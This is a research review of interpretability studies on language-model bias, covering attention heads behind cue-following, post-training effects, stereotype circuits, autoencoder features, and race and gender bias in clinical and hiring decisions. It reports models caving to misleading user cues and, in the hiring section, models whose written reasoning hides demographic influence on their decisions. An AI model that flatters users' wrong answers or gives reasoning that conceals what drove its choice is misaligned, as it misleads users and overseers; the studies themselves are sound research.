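They call a head a reader if it usually attends most to the letter of the cued option, and a writer if it usually attends most to something else but reverses many flips when patched. The evidence that readers pass the cue to writers is thin, despite the names. In Gemma-2-2B, the only model where they tested this, patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only 1 if the writers kept their original outputs. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, and 3 if the writers kept their original outputs, so the writers pass on other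 heads' effects too.

The attention measure is also ambiguous. The cued letter labels one of the options, so a reader may attend to it because the model is about to choose that option. Even without a cue, readers in two model families attended most to that letter on 22% to 47% of the questions where the model chose it, compared with 4% of those the model answered correctly.

Much of the shared circuit may be the ordinary mechanism for choosing an option, since the strongest heads in Llama and OLMo-2 are the decision heads involved in persuasion. Disabling OLMo-2's decision head reduced caving from 58% to 48%, but it also reduced accuracy without a cue from 100% to 83%. A label-swapped run like the one Chen and colleagues used would help show whether the eight heads do more than pass on the model's selection.

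### Copying weights from the base model

Activation patching shows which heads matter while a model runs, but not whether post-training changed them. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore copies a component's weights, rather than its activations, from one version of a model to another. For attention heads, it copies only the query and output weights, because several heads may share the same key and value weights.

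Gupta and colleagues copied these weights for three readers and three writers from base models into tuned ones. If tuning had caused cue-following by changing these weights, the copy should have made the tuned models choose the cued option less often. Tulu-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning chose the cued option on 80% of the test prompts before the copy and on 81% to 82% after it. For the tuned Gemma-2-2B, the rate went from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

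Copying the first 12 layers of the tuned Tulu model into its base model raised the rate from 21% to 90%, so copied weights can change behaviour in this setup. However, the main test copied base weights into the tuned model instead, and the copied heads still received input from that model's other layers. The difference between the base and tuned models therefore doesn't seem to lie in these heads' own query and output weights, but tuning may have changed their input.

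### Why the chat format misleads

Researchers usually test the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model with identical prompts in the chat template, but a base model may barely answer in that unfamiliar format. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested both versions in plain text. The table shows how often each version caved to the cue on questions that both answered correctly without it.

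| Model | Plain text, base → tuned | Chat format, base → tuned | Questions compared in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% → 62% | 0% → 62% | 37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% → 25% | 2% → 37% | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 58% | 0% → 48% | 40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% → 19% | 46% → 14% | 207 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% → 8% | 20% → 15% | 88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% → 43% | 19% → 77% | 31 |

In the chat format, instruction tuning seems to make four of the models follow misleading cues much more often. In plain text, only OLMo-2 shows an increase, and it is no longer significant when the generated text is scored instead of the letter probabilities. Four of the other five models follow the cues significantly less often after tuning.

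Four of the base models answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in the chat format without a cue, which left few questions for comparison. Those questions are also an odd selection, because some may have been answered correctly by luck. A model that gave the same letter to every question would get some right and never switch to the cued answer, so it would appear perfectly resistant to the cue.

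The same problem affects an earlier study with the same first author, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), which concluded that alignment tuning largely shapes these biases. Base and tuned models received identical prompts with seven types of cue. The base Llama-3.1-8B caved 11 times and resisted 3,162 times, a caving rate of 0.3%, while the tuned version caved on 47% of the questions it had answered correctly. Yet in the October study, the same base model caved on 75% of the matched questions when they were presented in plain text.

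The July study also tested whether the base models' activations contained a signal from the cue, by training probes on those activations to predict which prompts would make the tuned model give in to the cue. In four of the five families, the probes' AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.09 higher with the cue in the prompt than without it. But this test used the same chat prompts, so it cannot show that the signal would also be weak in plain text.

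Independent evidence supports the October account. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) simulated other agents who disagreed with a model's correct answers. Across four model families, base models abandoned those answers more often on average than tuned models did. Using patching, the researchers traced the effect to attention in a few middle layers.

Testing in plain text also has a drawback, because a tuned model is normally used in chats. The plain-text comparison is better for finding out where the tendency comes from, because the model can answer in that format both before and after tuning. But people who use the tuned model care more about how often it caves in the chat format.

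### Two hundred ordinary examples

Very little training is enough to make a base model follow cues in a chat. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 general assistant examples that contained no cues. On questions where Meta's own tuned version of Llama follows the cue, the resulting models chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of the prompts. The full Tulu model, after supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples, did so on 80%. Even models fine-tuned on 200 coding examples did so on 81% to 91%.

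These rates cover all prompts with a cue, including questions that the model gets wrong even without it. The models tuned on 200 general examples answered only 48% to 54% of questions correctly without the cue, compared with 73% for the full Tulu model, and this lower accuracy may have made them easier to sway. However, the small and full training runs led to about the same susceptibility on a separate set of questions that the researchers had not selected for caving.

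The tendency to follow misleading cues that appears after training on general examples also seems to depend on the eight heads identified in Meta's tuned Llama. Patching those heads undid 54% to 73% of the flips in models trained this way, while patching random sets of heads undid at most 3%.

Adding dialogue to the prompt can produce part of the same effect without any training. The researchers put eight ordinary exchanges before the question, either as chat turns with user and assistant roles or as the same text without roles. The caving rates below include only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue.

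| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct without the cue | Susceptibility | Caving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 0.31 | 77% |
| Base, chat format | 3% | 0.06 | 0% |
| Base, chat format, after eight turns with roles | 25% | 0.14 | 46% |
| Base, chat format, same text without roles | 14% | 0.04 | 0% |
| Tuned (Tulu), chat format | 56% | 0.47 | 63% |

The roles seem to matter beyond their effect on accuracy. On 41 prompts that the base model answered correctly after either version, it followed the misleading cue on 46% with the roles and on none without them. However, those prompts came from only 11 questions, and the effect was weaker in Gemma-2-2B.

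Correct answers and cue-following mostly appear together in these experiments. A simple explanation is that the examples teach the model to answer questions in a chat, and it then answers them much as it does in plain text, including following the cue. If so, a chat model can follow a misleading cue even if its developers never rewarded agreement.

The last row of the table suggests that tuning may do more than this. The tuned model has a higher susceptibility but a lower caving rate than the base model has in plain text. The two rows differ in format and in which questions the model can answer, so they don't show how much tuning itself strengthens or weakens the response to cues.

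### From preference optimisation to reinforcement learning

To isolate one stage of post-training, Gupta and colleagues compared models after direct preference optimisation (DPO) with the final versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 families, whose developers released the intermediate versions.

Susceptibility to misleading cues rose in 12 of 13 tests, by about 1 to 12 percentage points, and 11 of the rises were significant after correction for the number of tests. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where the released reinforcement learning update changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B model, so this test provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in large models. The models' confidence without a cue did not change reliably, so the final models were not simply less sure of their answers.

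Blank and colleagues found no such rise in OLMo 3, but they counted changed answers, a measure that can miss smaller shifts. The choice of training recipe can also matter more than the final stage, which added only 5 to 8 points in Tulu-3-8B. Meta's tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which starts from the same base, was about 15 points less susceptible than the final Tulu model.

### Swapping attention between checkpoints

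The final training stage, reinforcement learning, could make cues more effective by changing which tokens the model attends to or how it uses the information from those tokens. To distinguish these possibilities, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from before and after this stage. They ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded every attention weight in six middle layers, just below the first layer with a reader head. They then reran one checkpoint with the other's attention weights in those layers, leaving its own model weights unchanged.

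They scored the swap as they scored recovery, by the share of the difference in susceptibility that it closes. If the earlier checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.40 and the later one 0.46, a swap that raises the earlier one to 0.44 closes 0.04 of the 0.06 difference, or about 67%.

When the cue was a suggested answer, swapping attention between the earlier and later checkpoints transferred 72% to 73% of their difference in susceptibility in Tulu-3-8B and 61% to 62% in OLMo-2-7B. The later checkpoint's attention raised susceptibility, and the earlier one's lowered it by a similar share. Both models still answered correctly when there was no cue. However, the difference being transferred is small, at only about 6 points in a closely related test, and each swap test used fewer than 60 questions.

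Swapping attention in any six layers might disturb the model enough to have a similar effect. The researchers therefore decided in advance that the middle layers had to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set that excluded both the middle and reader layers. Tulu failed this test because two random sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference. Both included layer 17, which contains the main writer head.

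They then planned a second set of controls that also left out the writer's layer. In each model family, they drew 20 new random sets of six layers and tested each in both directions. All 80 tests moved less than 30% of the difference. In Tulu, swapping layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68% of the difference, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88% to 89%.

The second round of controls makes a general disturbance unlikely, but the first round still failed. The researchers used the same questions to discover the role of layer 17 and to run the new controls. The results support a region that includes both the middle layers and the writer, not the six middle layers alone. The attention pattern in layer 17 depends on everything the other checkpoint computed in earlier layers, so layer 17 may pass on a change that training made in one of those layers.

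In a further experiment, adjusting attention to the cue only at the reader heads accounted for none of the difference in Tulu and a little over a third of it in OLMo. This counts against the simple explanation that reinforcement learning makes these heads attend more to the cue.

### Ignoring the cue

If attention carries the cue's influence, reducing attention to the cue should reduce caving. Gupta and colleagues multiplied attention to the cue by a factor λ throughout the tuned Gemma-2-2B, then renormalised the attention weights. With the cue "I think the answer is X", the model chose the wrong option X on 84% of the questions, compared with 14% without a cue. Setting λ to 0.1 lowered this to 31%, removing about 75% of the increase caused by the cue.

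When the same cue pointed to the right answer, it raised accuracy from 57%, with attention to the cue fully blocked, to 98%. Setting λ to 0.1 lowered accuracy to 67%, removing 76% of that gain. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, the same change removed 85% of the added caving and 60% of the accuracy gain.

The mechanism therefore carries useful hints as well as misleading ones, and it is a bias only by a standard from outside the network. One such standard is that a cue should count for less when its source is less reliable. Gemma's main fault by this standard is that it hardly discounts cues from unreliable sources. When the user says "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then names a wrong option, Gemma still chooses that option on 71% of the questions.

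A good fix would have to help the model distinguish correct cues from misleading ones. Reasoning before answering can do this when the model can work out the answer itself. In Tulu-3-8B, reasoning reduced how often the model followed misleading cues from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Steering the model toward higher confidence was less useful. In 13 settings where steering raised confidence and kept accuracy high, the rate of following misleading cues tended to fall in seven and rise in six.

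### One mechanism or many

The July study seems to contradict the idea of a shared circuit. For each of its seven biases, Gupta and colleagues computed a direction as the difference between the average last-position activations when the model caved to the cue and when it resisted. For the six biases they could test on several datasets, a direction computed from some datasets predicted caving on another, with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. Subtracting the direction corrected 7% to 20% of the flips, at a strength that preserved at least 90% of the answers that had resisted the cue. Subtracting a random direction corrected less than 5%, so the effect of the computed direction is causal but modest.

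The amount of overlap between the directions depended on the model. Four of them had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.85 with one another in Qwen-2.5-7B, but their average similarity was only 0.07 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the directions for a suggested answer and a fake prior answer were partly opposed, although both cues give the model an answer to follow. The researchers concluded that the biases don't share a single representation.

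Two biases can have separate directions and still depend on the same heads, because a direction computed from averages can include differences that don't affect the choice. Suppose one number in the residual stream encodes the push towards the cued option, and two others encode details of the prompt. The direction for suggested answers might be (1, 2, 0) and the one for wrong examples (1, 0, 2), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.2. But if only the first number affects the choice, patching the heads that write it will undo both biases.

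In this example, either direction would work equally well against both biases. The real directions come fairly close to this. In Llama, at a stronger setting, a bias's own direction corrected 29.2% of the flips, another bias's direction corrected 21.9%, and a random direction corrected 0.8%. In Qwen, the figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. Directions with near-zero cosine similarity can therefore affect the answer in much the same way, which is expected if they feed into a common stage. A bias's own direction still works better than another's, which suggests that some of the mechanism is specific to each cue.

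*Gotta Catch them all* describes a similar combination in Gemma-2-9B-it. System prompts told the model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onwards, probes distinguished the three cases perfectly, perhaps partly because the system prompts differed. Without those prompts, probes were still 96.7% accurate at distinguishing situations designed to produce each kind of agreement. Yet all three kinds relied largely on the same attention heads. Of 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two kinds, and none was specific to either of the other two.

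The case for one mechanism is therefore strongest for the late stage, where the model selects an option. Different cues may still enter the network by different routes. When a user challenges a correct answer in a second turn, patching the October study's readers and writers reversed 75% of the resulting changes in Gemma-2-2B but only 44% in Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the effect of a challenge that names no answer depends less on opinion heads.

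Researchers could test this account by patching early-layer heads too, selecting them with one cue type and testing them on the others, as the October study did for heads in the middle layers. If patching the early heads worked only for the cue used to select them, while patching the later heads worked for all cues, the biases would depend on different early heads but share a later mechanism for choosing an answer.

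## Gender and racial stereotypes: from neurons to concepts

A stereotype can affect a model's choice even when the prompt contains no misleading cue. The word "nurse" alone leads many models to predict "she", because the two often appear together in their training text. In 2020, researchers began looking for the components behind such associations, mostly in base models. But a model also needs to represent gender and race for legitimate purposes, so a component that represents gender is not necessarily biased.

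### Direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied a method from causal statistics to language models. The usual example is a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin, which also affects their disease, so the drug affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a network, the change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head is the mediator.

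Bias here is the ratio y = P(he) / P(she) after "The nurse said that". In the worked example, the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and y is about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93.

For a mediator z, the other two effects are

direct effect = y("man", z from "nurse") / y("nurse") − 1

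indirect effect = y("nurse", z from "man") / y("nurse") − 1.

The direct effect is the relative change in y when the word changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the relative change in y when only the mediator changes, as in activation patching. If patching one neuron raised y from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1.

Vig and colleagues mainly tested GPT-2 models, none of them instruction-tuned. In GPT-2 small, patching 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as patching all of them. To test attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Ten of the 144 heads had as large an effect as all of them together.

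Many of the other components have the opposite effect, so a set of the strongest components can reach the full effect before the others are added. Neurons also interact. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects add up to 4.0, but patching them all at once has an effect of 112.3.

A bigger problem is that "man" states a gender, while "nurse" only suggests one, so a component with a large indirect effect may be part of how the model normally matches pronouns to people. One of the strongest heads, head 10 in layer 5, attends to the person the stereotype favours, and earlier work had linked it to working out whom a pronoun refers to. Removing it could reduce the model's bias but also damage its grammar.

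### From the profession to the pronoun

Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, traced the association in three larger base models. They replaced the MLP outputs at the profession's last token with those from a profession of the opposite stereotype, "wrestler" or "nanny". Doing this in layers 1 to 5 reversed the ranking of "he" and "she" in 75% of prompts for Llama-3-8B, 73% for Mistral-7B, and a smaller share for Llama-2-7B. For example, Llama-3 then continued "The architect yelled that" with "she" instead of "he".

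The next step was spread across many more components. Patching as many as 100 of the highest-ranked attention heads never reversed the order. In Llama-3, Prakash and Lee had to patch the whole attention output of about 15 layers to reverse it in 80% of cases. They propose that early MLP blocks attach a gender to the profession and that many attention heads then copy it to the last position.

A choice between two people may depend more on later layers. Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (*Attention Speaks Volumes*, 2025) gave the base model GPT-J a story about a grandfather and a grandson, then asked which of them was uncomfortable using a phone. Attention to the two people was strongest around the last third of the layers. Reducing attention to the favoured person in the three highest-ranked layers made the two probabilities more equal than reducing it in random layers did. However, they tuned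 the reduction separately for each prompt to make the probabilities as equal as possible, which guarantees some of the improvement.

### Circuits that change with the wording

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) ranked the connections, or edges, behind nationality and gender stereotypes in the base models GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. For nationality, they used prompts such as "Afghan people are so" and applied a sentiment classifier to the ten most likely next words. For gender, they used sentences about professions and counted stereotypically male and female words. The control prompts replaced the nationality with "Emirati" and the profession with "broadcaster", two words for which the models showed little bias.

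Removing the top 40% of edges lowered the bias score by more than 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, while the same drop in GPT-2 Large required removing 60%. Chandna and colleagues conclude that a few edges encode the bias, but 40% of Llama-2's 1.6 million edges is about 640,000. The score is the total probability of positive or male words among the top ten predictions, so it could also fall simply because removing edges damages the model.

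The top edges for nationality and gender hardly overlapped. Adding "As expected," to the nationality prompt changed most of its top edges, although the meaning stayed nearly the same. The gender edges were more stable, even between a sentence about a mistake and one about a miracle. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare also changed the top edges for nationality, although it left the bias unchanged. Edges found with one prompt and one version of a model are therefore a poor guide to where to intervene for another prompt or version.

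To measure side effects, Chandna and colleagues corrupted the top 400, 1,000 and 3,000 edges in the three models, respectively. They then tested whether the models could judge grammar and find names in text. The table shows the changes for the two nationality prompts.

| Model | Prompt | Bias | Grammar | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Original | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | With "As expected," | −30.4% | −18.1% | −12.6% |
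| GPT-2 Large | Original | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | With "As expected," | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2 | Original | −9.2% | −2.1% | −0.01% |
| Llama-2 | With "As expected," | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |

Reducing bias harms a model's performance on other tasks by varying amounts. For one prompt, Llama-2 lost about a third of its measured bias with almost no drop in performance. For gender, its bias fell by 25% to 29%, and its scores on the other tasks fell by about 4% to 7%.

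### Features in place of neurons

Heads and neurons are poor units of meaning because one of them can do several unrelated jobs. Knowing that a neuron affects the choice of "she" doesn't show whether it represents women, nurses or the grammar of pronouns. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore built circuits from sparse autoencoder features:

1. They split each activation into features plus an error term, which is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.
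2. They estimated the indirect effect of every feature and error term with integrated gradients.
3. They kept those above a threshold, then scored the connections between them in a similar way.

They first tested this on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects in the base models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. Explaining half of the performance with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The comparison favours features somewhat, because each error term counts as one node but can hold a lot of unexplained information. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted both models.

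### A classifier that relied on gender

Marks and colleagues then used feature circuits to repair classifiers meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They trained a linear classifier on each base model's activations, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and the classifiers learned to rely on it. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

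The circuit for the Pythia classifier contained 67 features, and the one for Gemma 46. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged whether the feature was relevant to the profession. They rejected 55 features in Pythia and 43 in Gemma, including some that promoted language associated with women. They set the rejected features to zero and retrained the linear classifier on the same biased data.

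| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia, features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, removed and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma, original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma, features removed | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, removed and retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

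The third column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, which should be 50%. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups. After retraining, both classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained on balanced data. Removing random features had almost no effect. Removing neurons worked poorly even when the researchers used the balanced labels to choose them, because the neurons that carried gender also helped identify the profession.

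Gender and profession always occurred together in the data, so the information used to separate them came from elsewhere. The autoencoders had learned their features from general text, where the two vary separately, and people also used such text to judge the features.

The test was easier than a real audit in two respects. The researchers who judged the features had designed the task themselves, so they knew gender was the shortcut. The classifier also never needed gender, so erasing it did no harm, whereas an assistant has to use gender correctly in many other tasks.

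### Removing stereotypes but keeping recognition

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether one can reduce a model's stereotypes without making it worse at recognising demographic groups. Their main experiments used the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-9B-IT. Each prompt listed eight words for the model to label. For names, the labels were races or genders, and the model's accuracy measured recognition. For professions, any strong link to a race or gender counted as a stereotype. In a third task, the model labelled each profession with the education level it requires.

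To measure stereotyping, they compared the labels P(c) with a reference distribution R(c):

KL = Σ P(c) · log(P(c) / R(c)).

The score is 0 when the two match. The reference was an equal split for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education.

They chose features by attribution, which estimates how much a feature contributes to the probability of the answer, and by correlation, which measures how consistently a feature is active when a particular label applies. They took the top 100 features per layer by each method and set them to zero. The table shows the main results when the model wrote the label after the word.

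| Features removed | Recognition of names | Change in stereotyping or education error |
|---|---|---|
| Race of names, by attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34.2% |
| Race of names, by correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | +23.6% |
| Race of professions, by correlation | 94.9% → 81.1% | +11.1% |
| Gender of names, by attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6.1% |
| Education, by attribution | not tested | +75.5% |
| Education, by correlation | not tested | −30.7% |

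Attribution worked best for race and gender but failed badly for education. After the ablation, the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for many professions, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. For teachers, it went from choosing "Bachelor" 75% of the time and "Master" 25% to always choosing "Bachelor".

The result for race is the strongest evidence that recognition and stereotyping can be separated, although stereotyping fell for engineers and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters. The evidence for gender is much weaker. Changes for three professions (cook, CEO and supervisor) are about as large as the net improvement across all 41. Each profession appeared only eight times, so a difference in a few labels could have produced that improvement.

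The order of the answer also mattered. When the model had to write the label before the word, every ablation of race features made racial stereotyping worse and substantially lowered recognition. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that racial stereotypes have one separate mechanism that researchers can switch off.

Some ablations also damaged the output. Removing attribution features for gender and profession raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another model, by 70.5%. The best race ablation raised it by only 3.4%.

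Shan and Mueller also tested gender ablations on sentences where the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. On sentences that contradict a stereotype, removing attribution features raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. Removing correlation features raised it to 78.6%, even though this had not reduced gender stereotyping in the profession task. The improvement may therefore be largely unrelated to the stereotypes measured in that task. Removing random features would be a useful control.

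A model can also encode a name's gender without using it in its replies. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, added men's and women's names to requests for emails and job applications, and found almost no effect on the replies. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could still identify the name's gender 71.7% of the time, but the replies to these requests seem to come from GPT-4, so the two results may not describe the same model. Wording that research associates with women, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", did lead to simpler and less formal replies.

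### Patient race in clinical decisions

A patient's race may be relevant to how common a disease is but irrelevant to the evidence in that patient's notes. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, using autoencoders trained on the corresponding base models.

Researchers trained a classifier to predict from feature activations whether a hospital patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In each model, the most predictive feature responded to references to African Americans. In hospital notes, it also responded to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

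Strengthening this feature made the models much more likely to say that a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered that share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason.

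This shows that the feature can change the decision, but not that race alone causes the change. The feature also responds to violence and arrest, so strengthening it may have added those ideas directly. Ahsan and Wallace also chose the steering strength partly by how many "Yes" answers it produced, so the effect is larger than it would be at an arbitrary strength.

Removing the feature worked well in a simple task. When the smaller model generated fictional patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and removing the feature lowered it to 46%.

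Removing race features hardly reduced bias on more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace described the patient as either Black or white in otherwise identical patient notes or pain-management cases, then compared the logit differences between "Yes" and "No". All five tests showed a gap between Black and white patients. Removing seven race features from the smaller model, or nine from the larger one, left the gap unchanged in three tests and reduced it by only 0.05 (from 0.51) and 0.03 (from 0.18) in the other two. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

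Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more spread out and mixed with clinical concepts in realistic notes. If so, removing it more thoroughly could also remove medical information that the model needs.

### Objections to features as concepts

A feature's label may be accurate only for the kind of text used to create it. A public catalogue describes one Gemma feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responds to heart-valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace had another language model relabel the features from clinical text, which produced more sensible descriptions. Relabelling is a reasonable solution, but it means that labels need checking in each new setting.

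Relabelling helps less when the effect is hard to interpret. Shan and Mueller found that some of the most influential features respond to dates, numbers and programming code. They see these as signs of formal language that the model associates with competence, and so with certain groups. A simpler possibility is that the features help the model produce the rigid list of words, hyphens and labels that the prompt requires. Removing the features while the model labels animals as birds or mammals in the same format would help distinguish between these explanations.

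Another objection is that the features depend on dictionary size. A small dictionary might have one feature for women, while a larger one has separate features for women's names, female pronouns and nurses. Neither is obviously the right set of concepts, and removing only the feature for names would leave the others in place. One reply is to test a group of features together, as Marks and colleagues did. The group then needs to have the same effect when researchers retrain the autoencoder with a different dictionary size.

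Simpler methods can match or outperform removing autoencoder features. In the medical study by Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, subtracting an average difference in activations worked better than removing features. For patient race, a plain instruction mostly worked better too. Researchers have also edited demographic directions directly for hiring decisions.

The best reply is that researchers can use an average difference only if they know what they are looking for and have data that isolates it. In the biographies, the average difference between professors and nurses would have mixed gender with profession, while individual features let people separate the two. Marks and colleagues also tried a simpler classifier that used only each biography's similarity to a list of named concepts. With Gemma, it reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for the classifier retrained without the rejected features.

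Features can also reveal associations that nobody thought to test, such as the one between Black patients and incarceration. In the clinical study, features were more useful for finding such associations than for removing them.

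## Race, gender and disability in hiring decisions

The usual test for hiring bias uses matched résumés that differ only in the candidate's name and pronouns. Early studies found that telling the model not to discriminate removed most of the bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that such instructions often fail when the prompt contains realistic details, and that editing the models' activations worked better.

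Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés for IT jobs, with names that suggest a Black or white man or woman. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, the shortest of which was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. When the prompts had few other details, four open-weight models recommended Black and white candidates for interviews at nearly the same rate. Adding Meta's name, the job locations and text from the company's careers page increased the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 percentage points to 11.

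The gaps between groups reached 12 points across models and settings, and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, including in prompts about General Motors and Palantir. Deleting Meta's statements about diversity made little difference, so those statements are probably not the main cause.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "Yes" or "No" about candidates for a job at Meta. Asking for brief reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These prompts still differ considerably from real screening, because they describe the company at length but hardly describe the job.

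### Written reasoning that hides the bias

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and GPT-4o, and found none. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet assessed the same résumé, which showed about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military, under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Claude described Williams's skills as transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected Baker, citing his military background and an outdated résumé format.

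Claude changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and it never acknowledged this in its reasoning. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but random variation would not give Black and female candidates an advantage of 10 to 11 points.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unstated biases. A language model reads a few inputs, proposes attributes that might influence the decision, and writes versions of each input with and without them. The researchers call a bias unstated if the attribute significantly changes decisions but the tested model cites it in at most 30% of its responses where the decision changed. On the résumés that Karvonen and Marks used, they found unstated gender and racial biases, each in five of seven models. The effects were 3 to 5 points and again favoured women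 and Black candidates.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more often than the other models. It brought up one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. However, the method also counts a mention when a model dismisses a demographic detail as irrelevant, as Grok sometimes did with loan applications. So mentioning race more often doesn't mean Grok describes race's influence correctly.

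Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily reduce bias. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on loan applications and found the same number of unstated biases in both. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models and found that asking for reasons reduced bias in some and increased it in others.

### Effects across models and occupations

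In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 20 instruction-tuned models and 9 base models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. Each prompt describes a job and two candidates with different qualifications, and the model picks one candidate. The résumés explicitly state each person's gender, race and disability status. Every model made 70,800 of these choices.

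To separate demographics from qualifications, they fitted a regression:

log(odds of choosing i over j) = Σ β_d · (d_i − d_j) + effects of qualifications and order.

Here d is a demographic attribute, such as being a woman, and β_d is its effect on the log-odds of being chosen. In the tuned models, β_d for women is 0.119. If two candidates were otherwise identical, these models would choose the woman about 53% of the time (odds of e^0.119, or about 1.13 to 1).

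The table compares the average effect in tuned models with the results of a meta-analysis of 169 experiments on human employers. In those experiments, researchers sent out fictional applications and counted the positive replies.

| Comparison | Tuned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | +13% | +4% |
| Black and white candidates | +9% | −32% |
| Disabled and non-disabled candidates | −6% | −41% |

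All the tuned models favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The effect of disability varied, with some models favouring disabled candidates.

The direction of the difference between the models and employers is clearer than its size, because the models had to choose between two people, whereas an employer could reply to both or neither. Estimates of employers' bias also vary widely. One large experiment with Fortune 500 companies found that Black applicants received only about 9% fewer positive replies than white applicants.

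In other tests, the direction of bias can change with the wording of a job advertisement or the decision the model is asked to make. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, but put them at a disadvantage when it used language about cultural fit. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models rated women as more qualified but recommended lower pay for them.

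*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no significant effect of demographic cues on the scores or rankings that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to CVs. Changing the cues altered the shortlists about as much as rerunning the same CVs did, or less. Variation between runs can hide a bias, so the result doesn't show that these models have none.

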